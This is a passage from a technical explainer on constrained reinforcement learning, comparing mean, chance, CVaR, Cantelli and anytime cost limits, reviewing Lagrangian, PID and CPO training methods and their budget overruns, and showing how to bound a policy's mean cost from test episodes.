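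A cruder approach avoids that computation by replacing the chance limit with a mean limit. It relies on Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of a cost of x or more is at most the mean cost divided by x. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) mentions earlier work that uses this approach. To guarantee that at most 10 percent of episodes cost 25 or more, the operator would set a mean budget of 2.5. This budget is safe but strict, as it rejects the example policy, which has a mean cost of 10 and still meets the 10 percent limit.

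### Limiting the average of the worst tenth

CVaR takes account of how bad the bad episodes are. For a tail that contains a share α of all episodes, it is

CVaR(C) = min over η of {η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α}

where η is a trial threshold. With α = 0.1 and η = 0, the example gives 0 + 10/0.1 = 100, and no other threshold gives less. If the ten costly episodes cost 10,000 each, the CVaR would be 10,000. With a wider tail of 20 percent, the worst 20 episodes include ten with zero cost, so the CVaR falls to 50. At 100 percent it equals the mean.

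To calculate CVaR in the example, an auditor should sort the episodes by cost and average the worst ten. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), like many papers, also writes CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR. This formula is correct when costs vary continuously, but here VaR at 10% is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and wrongly gives 10.

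A planner can find the best policy under a CVaR limit by fixing η first. The condition then becomes an ordinary mean budget on the excess above η:

E[max(0, C − η)] ≤ α(d − η)

If the state includes the cost so far, each value of η gives a standard constrained problem. The planner solves this problem for many values of η and keeps the best result. The extra state variable and the repeated solving make this much slower than solving a single linear program.

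Mixing two policies can also break a CVaR limit that each meets alone, which cannot happen with a mean budget. Suppose policy A always has a cost of 25, while policy B has a cost of 50 in 5 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR at 10% of 25, so both meet a limit of 25. If the operator tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, 2.5 percent of episodes have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of 25. The worst tenth then averages 31.25, which is over the limit.

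Controlling the cost of a small share of the worst episodes requires a lot of data. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) studies a planner that simulates possible futures before it acts. The number of simulations sufficient for the paper's guarantee grows with the inverse square of the share of worst outcomes it covers, so moving from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth multiplies that number by 100.

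### Cantelli's inequality and the Canary method

Cantelli's inequality bounds the tail using only the mean and the standard deviation. An operator who wants at most a share δ of episodes to exceed d can require

mean + standard deviation × √((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d

The example policy has an average squared cost of 1,000, so its variance is 1,000 − 10² = 900 and its standard deviation is 30. For δ = 0.1 the square root is 3, so the left side is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100. This equals the policy's CVaR because no cost distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has a higher CVaR at 10% than the example.

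For other tail shares, the bound can be far too cautious. With δ = 0.02, the square root is 7 and the left side is 220, more than twice the cost of the worst episode. At the same d and δ, any policy that passes the Cantelli test also meets the CVaR limit, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance limit.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) turns this test into a training method called Canary. Its main advantage is steadier estimates, because the mean and standard deviation use every episode that has a cost, while a method that targets the worst 2 percent of episodes uses only 2 in 100. This advantage depends on costs being common. In the example, only 10 percent of episodes have any cost, so Canary would gain nothing at δ = 0.1.

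The standard deviation needs the average of C², which is not a simple sum over steps. Tangri and Calliess turn it into one by keeping track of the cost so far, yₜ:

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

For instance, if an episode has costs of 3 and then 4, the sum is 9 + (16 + 24) = 49, which is 7². Canary can then update the policy much as *Constrained Policy Optimization* does.

Canary was tested on three simulated tasks with 30 seeds each. At most 2 percent of episodes were allowed to exceed the cost limit. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, a similar method that limits CVaR. A seed counts as safe if it met the 2 percent limit on average over the second half of training.

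| Task and cost limit | Canary, safe seeds | Canary, return | CVaR-CPO, safe seeds | CVaR-CPO, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a limited battery (150) | 100% | 81 | 0% | 123 |
| Navigation around hazards (100) | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy grid (5.5) | 87% | 0.67 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable on every task but always had a lower return. On the walking task, only 0.2 percent of its episodes exceeded the limit, a tenth of the share the operator allowed, so it gave up much of that return for more safety than the operator required.

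The results also show less about the Cantelli test than they seem to, because every seed on the first two tasks still failed it in the second half of training. Most met the 2 percent limit anyway, since Cantelli's inequality allows for a worse distribution than the one that occurred. But assuming a normal (bell-shaped) distribution would have been a much worse mistake. On the walking task, it would have underestimated the chance of an overrun by a factor of about two million.

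### Limits without exceptions

An anytime limit requires the running total cost to stay within budget at every step of every possible episode. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the total cost of every episode. The two limits differ when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a car cannot run on expected or future gas, so its tank must never be empty, even if it would refuel later.

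The policy must again depend on the cost so far. Suppose the first step costs either 0 or 25 by chance, and the second step offers a reward at a cost of 25. Under a limit of 25, a policy that tracks the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, while a policy that doesn't track it must always forgo the reward.

McMahan and Zhu show that the best policy under an anytime limit doesn't have to randomise, which removes one objection to constrained policies. But finding it is NP-hard, even with one state and two actions, because choosing actions within the budget resembles the knapsack problem. They therefore give faster methods, whose policies may slightly exceed the budget. They also show that policies designed for a mean or chance limit can exceed an anytime limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Lowering the mean budget to prevent this may lose most of the return.

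A limit on the cost of every step guards against a single very costly step. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* and the 2023 survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* both contrast it with a limit on the sum of costs over an episode. If the example's costly episodes each consist of 100 steps at a cost of 1, they satisfy a limit of w = 1 per step, but if each contains a single crash with a cost of 100, they violate it. The step limit also permits 1,000 steps at a cost of 1, so it does not control the total.

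Sources define a step limit differently. The survey applies it to the actual cost of every step, whereas *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) applies it to the expected cost of each step given the current state. An action with a 1 percent chance of a crash costing 100 has an expected cost of 1, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 1. A policy that meets the stricter limit on actual cost can be easy to compute if the transitions and costs are known. The planner removes every action that breaks the limit or could lead to a state with no permitted action, then solves an ordinary MDP.

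An operator may also want a separate mean limit for each starting state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that a policy can meet a percentile limit, or a limit on the overall mean, and still be unsafe from some starting states. Suppose all ten costly episodes in the example begin at one depot and the other 90 begin elsewhere. The policy meets a 10 percent chance limit, but every episode from that depot costs 100, so the policy would fail a separate mean limit for that depot. If instead one episode in ten from every depot cost 100, the mean from each would be 10 and the policy would pass.

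With a budget of zero, the mean, chance (with δ = 0) and anytime limits are equivalent, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is always zero. An operator who wants no unsafe events can therefore use the easy linear program. The choice of limit matters when the operator accepts some safety cost.

The delivery robot example shows how that choice can affect the return. Each row below uses a limit of 2 minutes per trip and, where a tail share is needed, sets it at 10 percent.

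| Limit | Largest share of fast trips | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 6.40 |
| Chance | 10% | 4.60 |
| CVaR | 4% | 4.24 |
| Cantelli | 1.7% | 4.10 |
| Anytime | 0% | 4.00 |

Every fast trip includes 5 minutes in the pedestrian zone, so the stricter limits can make fast trips less frequent but not safer.

### How bad the worst episodes are in practice

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution for policies trained on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium. They first tested five standard methods that target the mean cost. Three of them, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, each add an adjustable multiplier to a common training algorithm. The other two, FOCOPS and CPO (the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*), update the policy in other ways.

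In the three navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal or press a button while avoiding hazards, and each violation adds 1 to the cost at that step. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 test episodes with new layouts and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They called a policy tail-safe if this estimate of CVaR at 10% was also at most 25.

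| Method | Task | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
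| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The safety cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average, so checking the mean would be enough to reject them. Only CPO had a mean within budget, and it earned little return.

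A later test on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, gave a clearer case of a policy that is safe only on average. The mean cost over three seeds was 20 and the CVaR was 204. Ten episodes at 204 add up to 2,040, about the total cost of all 100 episodes, so the other 90 must have had almost no cost, as in the invented example. The policy's return was −0.1, so an operator choosing by return would have had little reason to pick it.

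The conclusion also depends on using the same number for both limits. A CVaR limit of 25 is much stricter than a mean limit of 25, and an operator might reasonably allow a higher average cost in the worst tenth of episodes. But every policy in the table would still exceed a CVaR limit of 100.

### Why tighter limits failed in navigation

The obvious response is to constrain the robot more strongly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1:

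- A network predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the policy pursues reward only where it can.
- The state includes the unspent budget, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget runs out.
- The multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the mean.
- A network predicts the whole range of future costs for each action, and training penalises the upper end.

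None of these constraints brought the CVaR within budget. As the constraints tightened on PointGoal1, the return fell towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. Under the two kinds of constraint also tested on PointButton1, the CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

A robot can incur such costs even when it achieves nothing. In the navigation policies whose costs Tetteh and Fleming traced over time, violations accumulated over much of the worst episodes. That would fit a robot that stays in or near a hazard, although Tetteh and Fleming do not establish that this happened. They suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, so that a penalty for cost also discourages the task.

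### Why the tail was controllable in locomotion

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body runs or walks and each step above a speed limit incurs a safety cost of 1. For these tasks, Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, which they adapted from earlier work. It explores optimistically during training and penalises the predicted average of the worst quarter of costs.

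On three of the tasks (Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah), all the policies trained with OQ-SAC were tail-safe. On the fourth, Walker2d, one of the five seeds narrowly failed, with a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had a CVaR of 0 and a return of 2,868, while SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 597 and a return of 3,255. On the four navigation tasks in the same comparison, neither OQ-SAC nor either of the two standard methods was tail-safe, and no mean return exceeded 8.

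The success did not depend on OQ-SAC's special features. Tetteh and Fleming removed the optimistic exploration in one test and the focus on the worst costs in another, and both versions remained tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was already tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d. It also became tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper when they trained it with a mean budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they tried this with only one seed. Tightening the mean budget can therefore be a simple way to control the tail, but one still has to measure the tail to check that it worked.

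Tetteh and Fleming explain the contrast by how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7 percent of the total.

This explanation partly restates the result, because a policy cannot be tail-safe at 10% unless at least 90% of its episodes are within budget. It is still useful for diagnosis, since more training may remove the remaining bad episodes if safe and rewarding ones are common, but the operator may have to change the task or the robot if there are none.

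Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards to separate the effect of hazards from that of the kind of task. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. With two hazards, the CVaR was 116, higher than with four, even though the policy kept 94 percent of episodes within budget and so met a 10 percent chance limit. Its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each setting had only one seed and none of the policies was tail-safe, so the experiment does not show that fewer hazards make the tail controllable.

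The main comparison has a similar weakness. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did. The cause could be the layout of the hazards, the way costs arise or another difference between the two groups. Most results also rest on three seeds, and each CVaR estimate on ten episodes, so small differences between methods are unreliable. The large excesses in navigation are harder to dismiss because they appeared with several methods on several tasks.

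### When the average is the right thing to limit

A mean budget suits harms for which the total matters, such as pollution, electricity use or minor injuries, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of episodes. Suppose a rival to the example policy costs 20 in every episode. Its CVaR is 20, so it meets the tail limit of 25 that the example policy fails. But over 100 episodes its total cost is 2,000, compared with 1,000 for the example policy. If each unit were an equally serious injury, the tail limit would accept the policy that causes twice as many injuries and reject the other.

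A tail limit suits harms that grow faster than the recorded cost. One patient who receives 100 units of excess radiation may die, while 100 patients who receive one unit each may never notice. Chemingui and colleagues make the same point about robots and medical systems, where a single catastrophe can outweigh thousands of successful runs. A tail limit also suits cases where each episode affects a different person, because low costs in the other episodes don't help the person in the worst one.

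A defender of mean budgets can reply that the cost function should count a catastrophe more heavily. Chemingui and colleagues' own formulation does something like this by limiting the average of h(C), where h is a function the designer chooses to emphasise high totals. A chance limit is the special case where h is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. So part of the disagreement is about what to average. But to choose h, the designer must again weigh injuries against scratches, and people may find it easier to agree on a maximum for the worst tenth of episodes.

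Operators can also combine limits. McMahan describes a self-driving vehicle with an anytime limit on fuel so that it reaches its destination, a mean limit on carbon dioxide because emissions add up, and a chance limit on wear and tear.

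## Training the candidates, and why they miss their budgets

An operator who has decided what to limit still needs policies to choose from, and training usually produces many. Changing the algorithm, the budget or the random seed produces a different policy for the same task. Training programs also save copies of the policy along the way (checkpoints), and each copy is another candidate. Three algorithms, three budgets, five seeds and four checkpoints per run would give 180 candidates. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated robot tasks that run on graphics chips, and a standard training run of 500 million steps on one of them takes 13 minutes.

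All 180 candidates would have a budget in their settings, but many could exceed it in use, partly because of how training works.

### The Lagrangian training loop

The most common method adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ in turn. Each round has four steps:

1. Run some episodes under the current policy.
2. Estimate its return and mean cost from them.
3. Raise λ if the mean cost exceeds d and lower it otherwise: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).
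4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c.

Some programs update the policy before λ. When the policy is a neural network, its update uses advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is how much more reward taking action a in state s brings than the policy's usual behaviour there, and A_c(s, a) is the same for cost. Training makes actions with a high A_r − λA_c more likely.

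Suppose the delivery robot starts with the best policy for its 2-minute budget, which takes the fast route with probability p = 0.4, but λ starts at 0.6, half its correct value of 1.2. The step size η is 0.5, and each policy update changes p by 0.08 × (6 − 5λ), where 6 − 5λ is the slope of the penalised return. The last column shows the results of a modified update, explained below.

| Round | Fast share, p | Minutes per trip | λ after its update | Minutes with a proportional term |
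|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Round 7 is the same as round 1, so with the plain update the cycle repeats forever. In round 2, λ reaches its correct value, but the robot is already 60 percent over budget. In round 4, the cost is right, but λ is too high and pushes the robot towards the slow route.

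Training used a budget of 2 minutes per trip in the pedestrian zone, but stopping after round 2 gives a policy that spends 3.2 minutes there, and stopping after round 5 gives one that spends 0.8. Over a full cycle, the time in the zone averages 2 minutes and the return averages 6.4. An operator could therefore get the best policy within the budget by picking one of the six checkpoints at random before each trip, but most people keep a single checkpoint.

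How quickly λ changes also matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy breaks its limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too strongly. Convergence proofs usually assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can exceed its budget for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, 2020) recognised the oscillation as a problem known in control engineering. The ordinary update is a form of integral control, in which λ adds up past overruns. It therefore keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is falling fast. When they trained a simulated robot to press buttons, λ trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

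Their remedy was a PID controller, the standard device for keeping a temperature or a speed at a set value. It adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = K_I × (sum of overruns so far) + K_P × (current overrun) + K_D × (latest change in cost)

An overrun counts as negative when the cost is under budget, and λ never goes below zero. The proportional term adds a penalty in proportion to the current overrun, so the extra penalty disappears as soon as the overrun ends. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising, before the overrun becomes large. The last column of the table shows the robot example with only a proportional term added, with K_P = 0.25. The first overrun remains, but the later swings shrink towards 2 minutes.

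On the button task, PID control greatly reduced the violations, but later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the PID method had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7), but one episode in a hundred cost 83 or more, compared with 64 or more for the ordinary method.

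In CRAX, PID control reduced overruns during training on every first-level task where either it or the plain update had any. But its finished policies were within budget in 79 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for the plain update. Reducing overruns during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the final policy will be within budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a newer controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It includes the plain and PID updates as special cases.

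### Solving a small constrained problem at each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) keeps the budget as a constraint at every update. Given the current policy π_k, it looks for a nearby policy π that solves

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to

- J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The averages use the states π_k visits and the actions π would take there. The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted mean cost. The second keeps the two policies similar by limiting D, which measures the average difference between their action probabilities. If each update could change the robot's p by at most 0.05, CPO would move it from 0.30 to 0.35, then to 0.40, and stop there.

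The prediction is exact for this robot because it makes only one decision. In a longer task, a new policy also leads to new states. A robot that learns to turn left at a junction may enter a crowded square, while the prediction still relies on states the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows an overrun of 140, more than five times a budget of 25. The actual overrun may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

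A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within budget, provided the first one is. It adds a safety margin that grows with the distance from the old policy. When γ is close to 1, the margin grows so fast that training takes tiny steps. CPO gives up the guarantee to take larger steps, and it solves the looser problem only approximately, using advantages estimated from a limited number of episodes. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute some of CPO's weak results to such approximation errors.

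### Training without a multiplier

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) replaces λ with a running cost allowance, b. Its method, budget-conditioned reachability, first ignores the reward and learns the lowest mean future cost any policy could achieve. V(s) is that cost from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same cost if the first action is a. The policy then seeks the most reward using only actions for which Q(s, a) ≤ b.

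The difficult part is updating the allowance. Suppose a robot with an allowance of 2 minutes among pedestrians considers a shortcut that uses 1 of them. Half the time, the shortcut leads to an empty street, and the robot needs no more minutes. Otherwise it leads to a crowd, and the robot needs at least 2 more. The shortcut has a Q of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the robot may take it. But if the robot then subtracts the minute it used, it has 1 minute left, and every action in the crowd exceeds that.

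Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a softer rule:

b′ = V(s′) + (b − Q(s, a)) / γ

Without discounting, the robot's new allowance is 2 minutes in the crowd and 0 on the empty street. These average 1 minute, and adding the minute already spent gives 2. In general, c(s, a) plus γ times the average new allowance equals b at every step. So if the initial allowances average d, the mean cost cannot exceed d, even though a trip that meets the crowd costs 3 minutes.

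This restriction can rule out good policies. At the depot, the delivery robot's fast route has a Q of 5, which exceeds the allowance of 2, so the robot must always go slow and earn 4 instead of 6.4. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule may be stricter than the original budget. In a simulated grid world with known transition probabilities, the loss of reward was small and disappeared as movement became more predictable.

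The proof also requires exact values of V and Q, but in practice the method learns them from a fixed set of past records. It attaches random allowances to those records, each large enough to permit the recorded action, and trains an ordinary algorithm on the result. The software does not strictly block forbidden actions. Brahmanage and Kumar instead rely on the policy staying close to the actions in its training data, and report that they needed no further penalty.

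The method was tested on 38 simulated tasks, with each cost divided by its budget so that anything above 1 was over budget. On the 21 tasks from one robot suite, its average cost was 0.57 and its average return was 0.38. A rival method had a higher average return, 0.54, but its average cost was 1.06. Costs also varied widely within tasks. On one button task the average was 0.79 with a spread of ±2.10, so some results must have been well over budget.

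### Underestimated costs

Off-policy training methods, which learn from steps recorded under earlier versions of the policy as well as the current one, often underestimate a policy's safety cost. They need fewer new episodes, which matters if every episode involves a real robot. But they rely on a network that estimates the future cost of each action, and the policy learns to prefer actions with low estimates, including those whose estimates are too low.

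This preference selects for underestimates. Suppose five manoeuvres all have a true cost of 10, but the network estimates 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The estimates are right on average, but the policy will favour the manoeuvre estimated at 7. If the method also uses these estimates to update λ, it lowers the penalty because the policy seems to be within budget.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) measured this bias in navigation tasks with a budget of 10. Early in training, the cost estimates were too low and the policies went over budget, both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues concluded that where costs are rare, underestimation is a bigger problem than the way the robot explores. Their method, COX-Q, combines the predictions of several networks and favours the higher cost predictions. When predicted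 costs exceed the budget, it also limits how far the robot may depart from its current policy in search of reward. On the navigation tasks, its bias shrank towards zero and its costs eventually fell below 10.

COX-Q still missed its budget in simulated traffic. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation each carried a safety cost of 10, and the budget was 0.01, which allows two such events in 2,000 episodes. In tests of that length, COX-Q had 103 events when overtaking, 14 at a crossroads and 21 at a T-junction. A PID-controlled method that doesn't reuse old data had 430, 214 and 289. Li and colleagues deliberately set the budget near zero so that the cars would stay over it and training would keep reducing the cost, so the budget doesn't describe the finished policy. They also trained each method only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

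### When small changes have large effects

Neural networks add another source of error because they generalise from one situation to similar ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example in methods where a network sets a separate λ for each state. The network can extend a hazard's high penalty to safe places nearby, so the robot avoids those too.

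The opposite problem arises when situations that look similar have very different costs. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms in *SafeOR-Gym* on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling production or switching power generators on and off. In these problems, a slightly different action can start a different sequence of tasks or use up a material needed later. They argue that these jumps in cost make policy updates unstable and λ noisy, and that delays between an action and its cost make this worse.

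In tests with a budget of 25, only 22 of the 64 combinations of algorithm and problem stayed within the budget. Eight of those came from an inventory problem on which every algorithm had zero cost. On three problems, the lowest costs any algorithm achieved were 71, 71 and 180. A conventional optimisation program can solve these problems while respecting every constraint, so the budget was possible to meet.

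In one of the problems, three compressors need maintenance during a month of production. The reward is minus the money spent on electricity and outside supplies, and the cost counts badly timed maintenance and unmet demand. The table lists the algorithms by return.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −274 | 11,461 |
| SAC with PID control | −274 | 11,461 |
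| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 |
| P3O | −1,188 | 752 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 19.9 |
| CRPO | −1,277 | 25.6 |
| CPO | −1,284 | 29.6 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −1,701 | 11,676 |

The two policies with the highest return exceed the budget by a factor of more than 450. A plant that hardly runs would produce such figures, because it saves electricity but leaves customers without supplies. Only TRPO-Lagrangian stays within budget, and it ranks fifth by return. Ramanujam and colleagues also ranked the algorithms by weighted sums of reward and cost, and the two SAC policies ranked highest on this problem, although an operator who had to stay within a budget of 25 would have to discard both.

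### When training and test costs differ

A policy can also appear to meet its budget in training but exceed it in testing. Ramanujam and colleagues compared the average cost in the last round of training with the cost in ten test episodes. They counted a gap as significant if it exceeded both 100 units and 30 percent. On six of the eight problems, at least one algorithm had such a gap. Five of those six problems have no chance events, so bad luck in the test cannot explain those gaps.

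Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that, in methods that reuse old data, the stored steps no longer match what the current policy does. Many such methods also explore during training in ways that the finished policy does not, so the training and test costs measure different behaviour. But P3O and FOCOPS, which learn only from fresh episodes, had large gaps as well. For P3O, Ramanujam and colleagues point to a penalty that adapts late or erratically. Training cost can also be higher than test cost. On the inventory problem, P3O's cost differed significantly between training and testing, and its test cost was zero, so its training cost must have been higher.

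### Landing just over the line

The overruns in CRAX were usually much smaller. Tomilin and colleagues tested eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25, and averaged the results over ten seeds. PPO-Lagrangian was within budget in 23 of the 24 cases, FOCOPS in 20, the PID method in 19, P3O in 17 and CRPO in 14. In the five cases where the PID method went over budget, its cost was between 25.2 and 26.5.

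We should expect such near misses from a method that works well. The best policy usually uses the whole budget, so successful training pushes the policy toward the limit, and a small error determines whether the policy exceeds it. Hazra and colleagues add that many penalty methods do nothing until the policy has crossed the limit. Their alternative gives a small bonus for staying within the limit, which gradually turns into a penalty as the cost rises.

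The CRAX averages also give little information about any single policy, and an operator deploys only one. If ten seeds average 24.9, several of them may be over 25. Even when a run ends within budget, its earlier checkpoints may exceed it. Tomilin and colleagues traced the training of four methods on a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit. All four ended within budget, but three went over it during training.

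### The training budget is a setting

The training budget, like the learning rate or the seed, influences the finished policy but doesn't guarantee its cost, which can end up above or below the budget. SAC-Lagrangian, trained in CRAX with a budget of 25, ended with costs of 5.4 on one task and 0.4 on another. A candidate trained with a budget of 35 might therefore meet a limit of 25, while one trained with a budget of 25 might exceed it.

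The designer can vary the training budget, but the operator fixes the limit d in advance and applies it to every candidate. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, its costs rose and fell with the budget on every task. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return by more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a safety margin can sacrifice a lot of return. A designer facing a limit of 25 could train some candidates at 15, some at 20 and some at 25, then judge the feasibility of all of them against the limit of 25. If a supplier says only that a policy "was trained with a cost limit of 25", the buyer still doesn't know the policy's actual cost.

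## Measuring return and cost from test episodes

The most direct way to measure a trained policy's cost is to stop training, run the policy for many new episodes and record the results. This requires a simulator or real trials that are safe enough to run. Without either, the operator has to rely on past records. The measured mean cost is only an estimate, so the operator also needs to know how far above it the true mean cost could be.

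### Fixing the test conditions

The operator should already have fixed the budget, the cost function and the episode length. Before the first test episode, the operator should write down the exact policy version, the mix of starting states, the number of episodes and the accepted risk of error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that changing how often a robot's controller acts, or how much history it receives, also changes the system under test.

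The operator should also test the policy the way they will later run it, with or without its randomness, because switching the randomness off can change the cost. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained policies to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. With PPO-Lagrangian, 12 of 3,000 test missions broke a safety limit when the simulator flew the policy's most likely plan, and 174 of 3,000 did when it sampled a plan from the policy.

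The formulas below assume that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026) meets this assumption in simulation by redrawing the starting state and all disturbances for each episode. The assumption is harder to meet with real robots because trials often share an operator, a setup or a long continuous run. For example, fifty trips on one rainy afternoon provide less information than fifty trips on different days.

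A test also covers only the conditions it samples. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore defines a policy's mean performance relative to a stated distribution of real environments. If a simulated pedestrian zone has half as many people as the real one, running more simulated trips will not correct the estimate.

### Mean cost and its upper bound

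Let R₁ to Rₙ be the total rewards in n test episodes and C₁ to Cₙ the total costs. Then

estimated return = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

estimated mean cost, C̄ = (C₁ + … + Cₙ) / n

upper bound on mean cost = C̄ + 1.645 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the episode costs, and s/√n is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean. The factor 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the operator repeated the test many times, the bound would lie above the true mean cost about 95 percent of the time. The bound is one-sided because only an underestimate of the cost can lead the operator to accept an unsafe policy. The high-confidence test for language models uses the same bound but replaces 1.645 with a value from Student's t-distribution, which is better for small samples.

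Suppose a policy has a budget of 25, and its measured episode costs have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 30. After 400 episodes the standard error is 1.5 and the upper bound is 24.5, so the policy passes. After 100 episodes the upper bound would be 26.9 and the policy would not pass, but this wouldn't show that it is over budget. For that, the corresponding lower bound, C̄ − 1.645 × s/√n, would have to exceed 25. When the budget lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive.

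The operator can estimate in advance how many episodes a test needs. If the true mean cost is 22 and the standard deviation is 30, the policy has an even chance of passing with about 270 episodes and an 80 percent chance with about 620. If the true mean is 24, an 80 percent chance requires about 5,600 episodes. Since good training tends to push policies close to the budget, many candidates will need large tests.

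### Rare large costs

The factor 1.645 relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent episodes is approximately normal. The approximation can be very poor when most of the cost comes from a few episodes. Suppose a policy incurs zero cost in 99 percent of episodes and a cost of 5,000 in the rest. Its true mean cost is 50, twice the budget, but a test of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no costly episode. In that case the measured mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero.

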